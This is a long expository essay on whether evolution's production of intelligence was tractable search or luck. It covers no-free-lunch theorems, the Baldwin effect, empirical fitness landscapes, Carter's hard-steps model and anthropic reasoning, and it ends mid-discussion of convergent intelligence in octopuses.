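Selection can improve learning, or anything else, gradually only if small changes in the right direction pay off. On most possible fitness landscapes they don't. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, gave exact form to the no-free-lunch result, that no search method is better than any other on average. Suppose an algorithm $a$ tests $m$ different genotypes on a landscape $f$, and let $d_m$ be the list of fitnesses it finds. Then for any two algorithms,

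$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2),$$

where the sum covers every possible landscape.

A small example with three genotypes, X, Y and Z, shows why. Each is either fit or unfit, so there are eight possible landscapes. Y is one mutation away from X, and Z is further away. If a search finds that X is fit, four landscapes remain possible. Y is fit in two of them, and Z is also fit in two, so testing Y next is no better than jumping to Z. For the same reason, an algorithm that always climbs is, on average, no better at finding peaks than one that always descends.

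Wolpert and Macready count only distinct genotypes, but natural selection tests the same genotypes over and over. Averaged over all landscapes, it would therefore do worse than a blind search that never repeated itself. It can do better only on landscapes whose structure suits it. If every animal since the first neurons had been one trial in a blind search, the search would have covered only about 106 bits. If brains needed more than that, evolution must have had a suitable landscape or a great deal of luck.

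### Dembski's argument and Häggström's reply

William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, used these theorems against evolution in his 2002 book *No Free Lunch*. The mathematician Olle Häggström sets out his argument and rebuts it in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (2007). Dembski starts by claiming that blind search could never have found a large animal's genome. Häggström agrees, and guesses that between one in $10^{1000}$ and one in $10^{1,000,000,000}$ DNA sequences of human length would produce a complex creature. Dembski then uses the theorems to argue that natural selection cannot be expected to do better than blind search, unless someone fitted the algorithm to the landscape or vice versa. He concludes that an intelligent designer produced the complexity of living things.

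Häggström replies that averaging over all landscapes amounts to assuming that each genotype gets its fitness at random, independently of every other genotype. He compares searching such a landscape to looking for the ace of spades in a shuffled, face-down deck. No order of turning over the cards is better than any other, because the cards you have already seen don't help you guess which of the rest is the ace.

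Real fitness landscapes are far from random. In a random landscape, changing one letter of a healthy person's DNA would be as bad as replacing the whole genome with random letters, which would almost certainly produce no creature. But at a mutation rate of $10^{-8}$ per letter, every baby is born with about 60 new mutations, and nearly all babies survive them. Similar genotypes tend to have similar fitness, which Häggström calls clustering. He thinks clustering doesn't require a designer, since similar causes usually have similar effects throughout nature.

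This defeats Dembski's argument, because the theorems only apply if fitness is scattered among genotypes, and we know that it is clustered. Clustering explains why most small changes do little harm, but selection also needs some small changes to lead towards a brain, and clustering doesn't ensure this. Suppose that 20 genes with two versions each have to be set exactly right, and that all the other combinations are equally useless. There are about 10.5 million pairs of neighbouring genotypes, and only 20 of those pairs differ in fitness. Nearly all neighbours have the same fitness, so nothing guides selection towards the working combination. Wolpert and Macready's result applies here too, if we average over every possible working combination.

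So Häggström's reply doesn't explain where the fitness landscapes that selection searches so well came from. The biologist Stuart Kauffman asked this question in 2000, before Dembski's book.

### How learning can turn a needle into a hill

One possible answer is that organisms reshape their own landscapes by learning. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulated a population searching for the kind of target just described. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the $2^{20}$ (about a million) arrangements is useful. Each connection has its own gene, with three versions. One sets the connection correctly, one sets it wrongly, and the third installs a switch that the organism can flip during its life.

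An organism gets 1,000 guesses. In each guess it sets all its switches at random, and it stops if the whole network is right. In the notation of Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, an organism that succeeds on guess $g$ has fitness

$$1 + \frac{19\,(1000 - g)}{1000},$$

and one that never succeeds has a fitness of 1. The population consists of 1,000 organisms. At the start, a quarter of the genes are correct, a quarter are wrong and half are switches. There is no mutation, and offspring inherit a mixture of their parents' genes but nothing that their parents learned.

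Without learning, an organism with 19 correct genes is no fitter than one with none. With learning, each correct gene increases fitness, as long as none of the others is wrong. The table follows from the fitness formula.

| Correct genes | Switches | Chance of success in 1,000 guesses | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 5 | 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 8 | 12 | 22% | 3.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
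| 12 | 8 | 98% | 15.2 |
| 15 | 5 | nearly 100% | 19.4 |
| 20 | 0 | 100% | 20 |

The fitness landscape now slopes up to the target, which was previously isolated. The expected number of successes among the first 1,000 organisms seems to be about 0.6, lower than Belew's estimate of about two. Only about three of the 1,000 have no wrong genes, and those three have 13 switches on average, not ten. The first success may therefore take a generation or two. After that, correct genes spread quickly and the wrong ones disappear, in well under 50 generations. By then, fewer than 50,000 organisms have lived, compared with the million or so that blind search would need. Many switches remain, because an organism with only a few of them learns the right settings almost immediately and gains little from having more correct genes.

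Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after one of the people who proposed it in 1896. *How morphological development can guide evolution* (2017) extends the idea from learning to changes in an organism's body during its life.

### What the simulation leaves out

Learning helps because a guess takes far less time and energy than producing a new organism. It doesn't reduce the number of combinations tried in this simulation, where 1,000 organisms with 1,000 guesses each can make a million guesses per generation, about as many as there are combinations.

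This saving is limited, because the number of guesses has to grow exponentially with the number of switches. With 100 connections, half of them switches, there would be $2^{50}$ settings, which would take about 36 million years to try at one guess a second. In ten years at that rate, an animal could try every setting of only about 28 switches. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014) reports that with 30 connections instead of 20, and the same 1,000 guesses, even an arbitrarily large population needs more than 1,000 generations. Belew had already pointed out how carefully Hinton and Nowlan chose their numbers. With half of the 20 connections as switches, 1,000 guesses is nearly one for each of the 1,024 settings.

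Santos and colleagues also dispute the claim that evolution never solves the problem without learning. An organism with all 20 correct genes leaves slightly more than one equally good descendant on average, even if all its mates are random, so the combination can spread. Hinton and Nowlan had thought that mating would break it up. In simulations with 1,000 organisms and no learning, the combination took over in 14 of 100 runs within 150 generations. With about 10,000 organisms, success was almost certain.

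But this doesn't show that selection can get around the problem, because a 20-bit target is small enough to find by chance. A population of 1,000 produces 150,000 organisms in 150 generations, and that many random guesses would find the target about 13 per cent of the time, nearly the same as the 14 runs in 100. The non-learning populations also had an easier start, with half their genes correct instead of a quarter. If the required population keeps growing with the number of genes as it did in the simulations, a 100-gene target would need a population of about $5 \times 10^{16}$, compared with ten million or so for our recent ancestors.

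Other simplifications matter more for brains. In the model, the organism has to recognize when its network is right, an ability that must have evolved earlier. It also learns by random guessing, which is a very poor method. Hinton and Nowlan expected better methods to strengthen their case, and an animal that can tell when it is getting closer could learn far more than 28 bits. But learning doesn't always speed up evolution. *The Baldwin effect under multi-peaked fitness landscapes* (2012) describes a model in which flexible traits speed up evolution on one shape of peak and slow it down on another. Santos and colleagues say nobody has found a clear case of the Baldwin effect in nature.

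Hinton and Nowlan concluded that the effect is of little interest if natural fitness landscapes already have convenient hills, but may be important if they don't. In a footnote, they say that evolution's success is a good reason to think the landscape is well structured, but not a good reason to think it would be well structured without learning.

### What measured landscapes look like

Biologists can now measure small landscapes directly by making every combination of a few mutations and testing each one. In 2006 Daniel Weinreich and colleagues did this for a bacterial gene whose enzyme breaks down antibiotics, in *Darwinian evolution can follow only very few mutational paths to fitter proteins*. Five mutations in the gene together make bacteria about 100,000 times as resistant to the drug cefotaxime. They can occur in $5! = 120$ orders, but resistance rose at every step in only 18 of them.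 If each mutation had helped regardless of the others, selection could have followed all 120.

A population needs only one route to a fitter combination of mutations, so Weinreich's result, though often cited as evidence of how constrained evolution is, also suggests that a landscape can be searched successfully. It is weaker evidence that landscapes are generally easy to search than it looks, because the researchers knew in advance that the combination worked, and a landscape chosen because it contains a known success may be easier than most.

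A much larger study avoids this problem by testing nearly every sequence in a region. *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (Papkou et al., 2023) edited nine letters of the *E. coli* gene for dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that bacteria need to grow. It measured how well bacteria with over 260,000 of the $4^9 = 262{,}144$ possible sequences grew in the presence of trimethoprim, a drug that blocks the enzyme. According to *How far can you go?*, a review of protein landscapes, only 17,774 (6.8 per cent) of the sequences were viable.

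Papkou and colleagues found 514 local peaks. Many uphill paths lead to the highest ones, so populations need not get stuck on the low ones. Which peak a population reaches depends heavily on chance.

The number of peaks is also a measure of how far this landscape is from Häggström's shuffled deck. Each sequence has 27 neighbours. If the same fitnesses were assigned to sequences at random, a viable sequence would have fewer than two viable neighbours on average, and about 45 per cent of viable sequences would be fitter than all their neighbours. There would be roughly 8,000 peaks, about 16 times the actual number.

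Other evidence is mixed. *How far can you go?* also describes a DHFR landscape with one overall peak that evolution could reach from most starting points, even though the effects of mutations depended strongly on each other. *Predictable properties of fitness landscapes induced by adaptational tradeoffs* (Das, Direito and colleagues, 2020) uses measurements of antibiotic resistance in *E. coli* to build a model landscape that is nearly smooth at low and high doses of the drug but very rugged in between. The same genes can therefore be easy or hard to improve depending on the environment.

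Ruggedness is a poor guide to whether a population can reach the high peaks. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) reports that with many genes, a landscape can have a single peak even if almost every pair of genes has mutations that are harmful separately but beneficial together. It argues that instead of ruggedness, biologists should measure how often evolving populations reach high fitness.

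All these landscapes are tiny compared with the problem of evolving a brain. Nine letters of DNA are 18 bits, so one generation of bacteria in a flask could try every combination blindly. The measurements show that real landscapes have structure, but not how search time grows with size, which is what the dispute about tractability depends on.

### Many genotypes, few forms

Researchers can study larger spaces by calculating what each genotype produces. Many genotypes produce the same form. For instance, huge numbers of RNA sequences fold into the same shape. A population can drift among these sequences without losing fitness. As it drifts, the set of sequences one mutation away changes, so a shape that was out of reach at first may later be within reach.

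In *The structure of genotype-phenotype maps makes fitness landscapes navigable*, Sam Greenbury, Ard Louis and Sebastian Ahnert (2022) examined how much this helps, using models of RNA folding, protein folding and the assembly of proteins into complexes. In each model they gave every form a random fitness and checked whether a path led from one form to a fitter target without fitness ever falling. They found such paths from almost any starting form.

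This result doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, because Greenbury and colleagues assigned random fitnesses to forms rather than genotypes. All the sequences that fold into one shape therefore share the same fitness. This strong clustering comes from chemistry, not selection.

Even if a path exists, a population may not find it soon. Srivastava and colleagues note that the study separately measures the chance that an evolving population reaches the target. Greenbury and colleagues simulated evolution between pairs of natural RNA sequences and found that populations were likely to use the paths. But Chatterjee and colleagues showed that, for sequences far from a target, drifting across a large flat region can take exponentially long. Brains may also be much rarer among genotypes than common RNA shapes are among sequences.

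Some forms are far more common than others, and the common ones tend to be simple. Iain Johnston and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, studied protein complexes, RNA shapes and a network of genes. They found that the probability that random mutations produce a form $x$ is at most roughly

$$P(x) \approx 2^{-aK(x) - b},$$

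where $K(x)$ is an estimate of the length of the shortest description of $x$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for the system in question.

Mutation produces repetitive and symmetrical forms unusually often because genes are more like instructions for growing an organism than a picture of it. Similarly, someone hitting keys at random will almost never type "AB" 500 times in a row, but if they are typing a computer program, a few lucky keystrokes could produce the instruction "print AB 500 times".

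Much of the brain's wiring may follow short rules, and this bias makes mutation more likely to produce such wiring than irregular wiring of the same size. Even so, if $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, a form that takes 20 bits to describe may arise only once in a million tries. Baum estimated the mind's program at 80 million bits, and no realistic number of tries would produce that in a single step. The bias can make individual steps more likely, but selection still has to preserve each one.

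### Rewarding the steps along the way

Richard Lenski and colleagues (2003) tested how much these intermediate steps matter in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*. They used Avida, software in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Each population had 3,600 programs, all descended from one that could only copy itself. The target was EQU, a function that compares two strings of zeros and ones and reports where they match. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions. Each instruction could be any of 26 kinds, so finding one particular program of that length blindly would be an 89-bit search, although many other programs would also work.

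In one experiment, programs got extra processing time for performing the logic function EQU or any of eight simpler functions, with larger rewards for the harder ones. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another experiment, only EQU earned a reward, and none of 50 populations evolved it.

Populations needed rewards for some simpler functions to evolve EQU, but no particular one of those functions was essential. They reached EQU by different routes, some of which included mutations that were harmful when they first appeared. Lenski and colleagues chose the rewards, so the experiment shows what evolution can do on a favourable landscape, but not that such landscapes exist in nature.

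For eyes, there is a good argument that nature did provide one. Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, started with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent layer and a dark one. They worked out a sequence of shapes in which the patch sinks into a cup, the opening narrows and a lens forms. Optics predicts that each small change sharpens the image. They needed 1,829 changes of 1 per cent, which multiply to a total change of

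$$1.01^{1829} \approx 80 \text{ million}.$$

They then assumed weak selection and little variation, so that the eye changed by only 0.005 per cent per generation. At that rate the whole sequence takes

$$\frac{\ln(80 \text{ million})}{\ln 1.00005} \approx 364{,}000 \text{ generations}.$$

With one generation a year, this is less than a thousandth of the time since animals first had neurons.

The calculation is strong evidence that a small change could always have improved the eye, because the benefit of each step follows from physics. It is weaker as an estimate of how long eyes would take to evolve, because Nilsson and Pelger assumed that suitable variation was always available and did not model genes or mutations. They also left out the nerves and brain that an animal needs to use an image.

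### From eyes to nervous systems

Nobody has come close to measuring a fitness landscape for cognition. Mapping nine letters of one gene took more than 260,000 strains of bacteria. The human genome has at least 220 million letters under selection, many of which affect the brain, and testing a brain takes most of an animal's life. Any claim about the landscape that led to human brains therefore rests on indirect evidence.

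The number of neurons, at least, can increase gradually, and living animals have brains of many sizes. By Nilsson and Pelger's arithmetic, going from the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* to the human $10^{11}$ would take about 2,000 steps of 1 per cent, or 390,000 generations, so the size of the change is no obstacle. But unlike with lenses, we can't use physics to predict that a 1 per cent change will be an improvement. Extra neurons always use more energy, and they may not make an animal behave better.

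An experiment with guppies gives some direct evidence that a slightly larger brain can bring a slight benefit. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy Reveals Costs and Benefits of Evolving a Larger Brain*, bred fish for large or small brains relative to their bodies. After two generations, the brains of the two groups differed by about 9 per cent. Large-brained females did better on a test of learning about numbers, but large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring. Whether the benefit outweighs these drawbacks must depend on the environment. The experiment selected among variation that already existed in the population, so it didn't measure how often new mutations improve a brain.

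Growing a brain from rules probably makes useful mutations more common. If the cells that produce neurons divide one more time, the number of neurons doubles, and the existing rules can wire up the new ones. Going from a worm's number of neurons to a human's takes only about 28 doublings. This fits Zador's and Worden's view that human brains mostly contain more of what other mammals already had. But it leaves open where the rules came from and whether simple early versions of them were useful.

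Duplicated genes or brain regions also give evolution spare copies to modify, but they don't always speed it up. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) describes an experiment on *E. coli* with one or two copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein. Researchers selected the bacteria for a change of colour. Those with two copies accumulated more mutations but did not consistently evolve the new colour faster, often because one copy stopped working before it became useful.

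The case for a favourable landscape therefore seems good for brain size and the sense organs, but weaker for the organization that makes human thought possible. Language, for example, might have improved by small steps, each useful to its speakers, or it might have had to cross gaps where several changes were needed together and were useless separately. Nobody knows how many such gaps there were, but a single gap of more than about 70 bits would have been too large for a blind search by every individual in our line of descent to cross, even on a generous count of those individuals.

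### Does "favourable landscape" just mean that evolution succeeded?

Calling a landscape favourable doesn't explain how evolution produced a brain on it if the brain is the only evidence that the landscape was favourable. The same objection applies to the "friendly" world of Rich and colleagues.

The claim can have content if it makes predictions that its rivals don't. Sober (2007), in *What Is Wrong with Intelligent Design?*, argues that testing a hypothesis means comparing it with an alternative, using independently supported background assumptions. The claim passes this test for the eye, because Nilsson and Pelger used optics to show that each step improves the image, and the optics would hold even if no animal had eyes. For brains, the rival hypotheses are that evolution completed a long and mostly unguided search, or that it was lucky.

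Biologists could now make some of the relevant measurements by introducing thousands of mutations into flies or worms and recording how each affects learning. If the landscape is easy to search, a reasonable share of the mutations should bring small improvements, and most of these should still help when combined with others. If improvements nearly always require several mutations at once, that would be evidence that the landscape is hard to search. Biologists could also compare the measured landscape with one in which the same fitness values are shuffled at random among the genotypes, as with the DHFR peaks. These experiments would cover only genotypes close to those of living animals, so they would provide little evidence about the ancient steps that led to brains.

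Researchers could study how the search grows by simulating the evolution of neural networks on tasks of increasing size, with and without rewards for partial success, and counting the organisms needed at each size. Steep growth even with partial rewards would favour the view that the search needed a great many organisms but evolution had enough. Slow growth would favour a tractable search, provided the researchers based the rewards on what animals need to survive and didn't choose them to lead to the answer. Lenski's experiment compared the two reward schemes for a single target, so it shows that intermediate rewards matter but not how fast the search grows.

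## Could the success have been luck?

Anyone who can ask how likely a human-like mind was to evolve lives on a planet where one did, however unlikely that was. Philosophers call this bias an observation selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with two scenarios. In the first, a smooth path of improvements leads from primitive nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In the second, there is no such path, and only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life produces such intelligence. In both scenarios, every civilization will find that evolution produced its ancestors.

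One success therefore can't show that a planet with Earth's resources would usually succeed. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* uses sonar to show that this bias doesn't affect everything that evolved here. People could have existed without bats, so if sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on Earth. If we start out thinking it equally likely that sonar evolves on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets like ours, finding it here makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first, whereas our own existence gives no comparable evidence about intelligence.

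### The trials on other planets

If luck could explain evolution's success, we should also count its trials on planets where it failed. Suppose that evolution has run a search like Earth's on each of $10^{22}$ planets in the visible universe. That multiplies the number of trials by $10^{22}$, which adds about 73 bits ($\log_2 10^{22}$) to what a blind search could cover.

| Who is searching | Bits covered on one Earth | Bits covered on $10^{22}$ Earths |
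|---|---|---|
| Apes and humans, last ten million years | 42 | 115 |
| Our line of descent since the first neurons, generously counted | 69 | 142 |
| All animals since the first neurons | 106 | 179 |
| All cells that have ever lived | 133 | 206 |

The extra planets matter for gaps that selection can't cross. A gap of 100 bits would have been too wide for our whole line of descent on a typical planet, but with this many planets, some lineage would almost certainly have crossed it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that Baum left other planets out of his argument against brute force, but including them wouldn't make a blind search for the whole mind feasible. At Baum's estimate of 80 million bits, that search would need about $10^{24,000,000}$ planets.

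An infinite universe removes the limit if it is varied enough, because everything with a chance above zero then happens somewhere, including a successful blind search of any size. *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) reports an estimate by the biologist Francisco Ayala that a planet with one-celled organisms has a chance of less than $10^{-1,000,000}$ of producing an intelligent species, which is over three million bits of luck. Our existence is consistent with even this estimate if the universe is large enough.

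But even in an infinite universe, some lucky histories are more likely to be ours than others. If one route to a mind needs 100 fewer bits of luck than another, and planets start out on both equally often, the first route will produce about $10^{30}$ times as many minds. We should therefore expect our history to contain little more luck than a mind requires. If selection can achieve a step toward a mind, nearly all observers will have got that step through selection, so luck is a plausible explanation only for the steps that selection could not achieve.

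### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter tried to infer how lucky we were from when humans appeared. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) sets out his reasoning. The Sun will shine steadily for about ten billion years, and humans appeared roughly halfway through. Carter saw no reason why the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence should match the lifetime of a star. If it were much shorter, we should have appeared when the Earth was young. If it were much longer, most planets would run out of time, and the few successes would probably come not long before the deadline. Carter thought a match would be an unlikely coincidence, and since we didn't appear early, he concluded that the typical time is much longer than stars last.

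In his model, intelligence requires $n$ hard steps in a fixed order. Carter describes a hard step in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time". Each step has a constant chance of happening per year once the step before it has happened. If the average waiting times $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_n$ are much longer than the time available, the chance of completing all the steps by time $t$ is about

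$$P(t) \approx \frac{t^n}{n!\,\beta_1 \beta_2 \cdots \beta_n}.$$

If three steps each take 50 billion years on average and a planet has five billion, its chance of completing all three in order is about $0.1^3/6$, or one in 6,000. Doubling the time would make that chance about eight times as high.

The waiting times cancel out if we look only at planets that succeed before life becomes impossible at time $\tau$. The share of them that have succeeded by time $t$ is $(t/\tau)^n$. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, give the average date of step $m$ as

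$$\frac{m}{n+1}\,\tau.$$

The steps are therefore evenly spaced on average, and the time left after the last one is about as long as the gap between consecutive steps.

The economist Robin Hanson explained this in 1998 with an example that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The easiest lock takes 0.01 hours on average and the hardest takes 100, and we hear only about people who succeed. In the successful attempts, the two easiest locks still open quickly, but the other three all take about the same time. Even if one lock took a million years on average, it would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in those attempts. We can't tell from the opening times which of the three was hardest.

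The time left in the habitable period does give some evidence of how many hard steps there were. The table assumes that this period lasts 5.5 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain.

| Hard steps | Average time left (billion years) | Chance of at least 1.1 billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 41% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 21% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2 in 10 billion |

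Carter at first assumed that life on Earth would last as long as the Sun, which implied only one or two hard steps. He suggested the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the evolution of the brain. Later climate models predicted that complex life would last only about another billion years, and he raised his estimate to five or six steps. Graham and colleagues have since lowered the count again. In their model, land plants can survive for up to 1.86 billion more years, which gives $4.4/1.86$, or about 2.4 steps. They add that intelligent life could still be extremely rare, because even a single step can be arbitrarily improbable.

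The model thus limits the number of lucky events but not their size. Shulman and Bostrom infer that luck can't have sped up evolution evenly through hundreds or thousands of steps. More than one lucky event is also unlikely in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If four earlier hard steps were scattered at random over 4.4 billion years, the chance that any of them fell within those six million is about one in 180. So if luck produced the human brain, it probably did so through a few large jumps, like crossing a wide gap by blind search.

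If a step has a built-in delay, such as waiting for oxygen to accumulate, there is room for even fewer hard steps. But an extinction could undo a step, and Shulman and Bostrom note that the model would then underestimate the number of hard steps. The planets that succeed would tend to be those where the steps happened close together, before a disaster could reverse them.

The model also predicts that most observers should live near red dwarf stars, but we orbit a yellow star. A planet that stays habitable ten times as long is 10,000 times as likely to complete four hard steps, and red dwarfs last far longer than the Sun and are about ten times as common as Sun-like stars. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) notes that the model makes our orbiting a yellow star much less likely, unless planets that always keep the same side towards their star are uninhabitable. Many planets of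 red dwarfs probably do this, so astronomers could eventually count the prediction for or against the model.

### Can the dates show how improbable each step was?

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues chose four transitions (the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, and intelligence with language) and estimated how hard they were. Earlier researchers had assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were.

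They asked how probable the observed dates are if each transition has a given average waiting time, and corrected for the fact that we could only observe a planet where all of them finished in time. A simplified version shows the main result. If all $n$ steps have the same average waiting time $\beta$, took a total time $T$, and had to finish within $L$, the corrected likelihood is

$$\frac{\beta^{-n} e^{-T/\beta}}{P(\text{all } n \text{ steps finish within } L)},$$

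which approaches $n!/L^n$ as $\beta$ grows without limit. It never falls to zero, so the dates can't rule out any degree of difficulty, however extreme. For four steps that took 4.4 of the 5.5 billion years available, the likelihoods compare as follows.

| Average waiting time for each step | Likelihood of the dates, relative to extremely hard steps |
|---|---|
| 100 million years | $3 \times 10^{-14}$ |
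| 500 million years | 0.09 |
| 1 billion years | 0.59 |
| 2 billion years | 0.89 |
| 10 billion years or more | about 1 |

The dates are strong evidence against a short wait at every step, but we can't use them to tell a wait of ten billion years from one of $10^{100}$ years, so the conclusion depends on what we thought possible beforehand. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat every order of magnitude as equally likely in advance, so they have to choose a maximum. In the simplified version, if the maximum is 100 billion years, there is about a 60 per cent chance that a typical step takes longer than the Earth has. Raising the maximum to $10^{19}$ years increases this to over 90 per cent, without any new evidence.

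They argue for allowing very long times because some transitions may have required a rare combination. Language, for example, might have required several genetic variants that were useless individually. But they acknowledge that others think language evolved gradually under selection. Nobody can set the maximum without a view on how wide the gaps were, which is what we wanted to learn from the dates.

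Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the transitions probably take longer than the Earth's lifetime on average, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. They also see a substantial probability that the odds are below one in $10^{24}$ per habitable planet, in which case we would probably be alone in the observable universe. Their evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second. They say their view would be overturned by, for example, another explanation for why the transitions took so long.

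### Was the Earth ready any earlier?

Mills and colleagues suggest that there were no hard steps, and that intelligence came late because the Earth's surface was unsuitable until recently. Earlier work had also linked life's timetable to its surroundings. The astrophysicist Mario Livio, for instance, argued in *How Rare Are Extraterrestrial Civilizations and When Did They Emerge?* that the match between evolution's timescale and the Sun's lifetime does not necessarily make civilizations rare.

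Oxygen is the main example. The atmosphere contained almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and reached roughly its present level only about 400 million years ago. The first complex cells probably needed a little. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, humans need more than half the present level, and an open fire needs nearly 90 per cent of it. So people could not have lived on Earth for the first 91 per cent of its history, however quickly brains evolved.

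Mills and colleagues also question whether events that seem to have happened only once were improbable. Other lineages may have made the same step and died out. Plants and algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium over a billion years ago, and biologists long thought that this had happened only once. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something similar around 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out long ago, we would probably never have learned of them. A successful lineage can also prevent repeats by occupying the available habitats or changing the environment. For example, life probably began without oxygen and later filled the air with it.

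Mills and colleagues say they have not refuted the hard-steps model. Their account explains why animals and humans did not appear sooner, but a suitable atmosphere doesn't make a mind likely to evolve. The delay might also have been luck. They argue that once photosynthesis began to release oxygen, the atmosphere needed only time to become suitable. But if the rise of oxygen was improbable, the hard steps would be geological instead of biological.

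If they are right about oxygen, we can infer little about the last step from when we appeared. The period suitable for humans began about 400 million years ago and may last another 1 to 1.9 billion years, so we appeared between 17 and 29 per cent of the way through. A single very hard step, on planets where it happened at all, would be equally likely to happen at any time in this period. A date in the first 29 per cent would therefore not be surprising, and it would not be surprising if the step typically took a few hundred million years either. The late start also barely affects how large a search evolution could have completed. Cutting the time from 600 million years to 400 million reduces it by less than one bit.

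Astronomers may eventually be able to test the two accounts with telescopes. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen should be common on older Earth-like planets. If photosynthesis that releases oxygen was a hard step, many planets might have simple life but very few would have oxygen. Either way, we would learn something about the early steps but very little about brains.

*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) responds to Mills and colleagues by proposing two hard transitions, the genetic code and symbolic language, which roughly match Carter's original pair. Both involve a code and something that interprets it. Genes are useless without the molecular machinery that reads them, but they also contain the instructions for building it. If a code $C$ specifies an interpreter $I = f(C)$, and the organism built with that interpreter reproduces the code,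 so that $C = g(I)$, evolution has to find a pair that satisfies both equations at once. Prokopenko and colleagues argue that populations near such a pair may tend to drift away from it unless they approach along a narrow path.

They present this as a conjecture. It gives a reason to expect a gap at language, where neither speaking nor understanding is useful without the other. But the gap might be narrow, because a few sounds that others half understood could already have helped a group hunt or avoid danger, and speakers and listeners could then have improved together. How much luck language required depends on how useful its crudest versions were, and we can't infer that just from the fact that speaking and understanding depend on each other.

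### Is our existence evidence that minds evolve easily?

So far we have assumed that our own existence is no evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. Some philosophers disagree. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, ten people come into existence in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, a thousand do, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms and have to guess how the coin landed.

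Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers that actually exist, called a reference class. If that group is everyone in the rooms, all of them would be in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1 per cent of them after tails. Finding yourself in one of those ten rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption (SIA) is that your existence is itself evidence for possibilities with more observers. Adding it to SSA makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you look at your room number, so the two effects cancel out and heads and tails end up equally likely.

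Suppose that $10^{22}$ planets have life. One hypothesis is that one in ten of them produces intelligence, and a second is that only one in $10^{22}$ does. Even under the second, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one planet produces intelligence. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence therefore barely favours the first hypothesis. Under SIA, our existence multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by $10^{21}$, because the expected number of planets with observers is $10^{21}$ times larger under the first. We would get the same ratio by ignoring the selection effect and treating Earth as a planet picked at random.

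SSA also counts against luck when the universe has too few planets for success to be likely even once. If the chance of success on each planet were one in $10^{1000}$ and there were only $10^{22}$ planets, there would almost certainly be no observers. Such extreme luck is compatible with our existence only if the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see. If it is infinite, both hypotheses predict infinitely many observers, and we need another rule to compare them.

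Shulman and Bostrom argue that even if the biological evidence made their hard scenario a trillion trillion times as probable as their easy one, someone who accepts SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve. The only limit on this conclusion is that SIA favours hypotheses with more observers who see what we see, including a late arrival and no sign of aliens. They could therefore accept that intelligence evolves several orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system.

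An argument about biology is hard to trust if almost no biological evidence could overturn it. SIA also implies that if there is any chance that infinitely many observers like us exist, we should be certain they do. Its defenders accept this and no longer consider luck a serious explanation. Philosophers haven't settled the matter, and anyone who rejects SIA needs evidence against luck that the selection effect doesn't undermine.

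### Clever animals outside our own line

Animals that became intelligent separately from us provide such evidence. Our existence guarantees that every innovation a human mind requires happened at least once among our ancestors, but not that any of them happened again in another lineage. Biologists call this repetition convergent evolution.

Suppose that 30 other lineages started from a similar point to ours, and that each had a one-in-a-million chance of evolving complex learning and tool use. On a planet with observers, our own lineage would have evolved them whatever the odds. The chance that three or more of the other lineages also evolved them would be about four in $10^{15}$. If three did, we could conclude that the odds were much better than one in a million.

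Of these cases, the octopus is the most distantly related to humans. Their last common ancestor lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they remember, signal visually and use tools.

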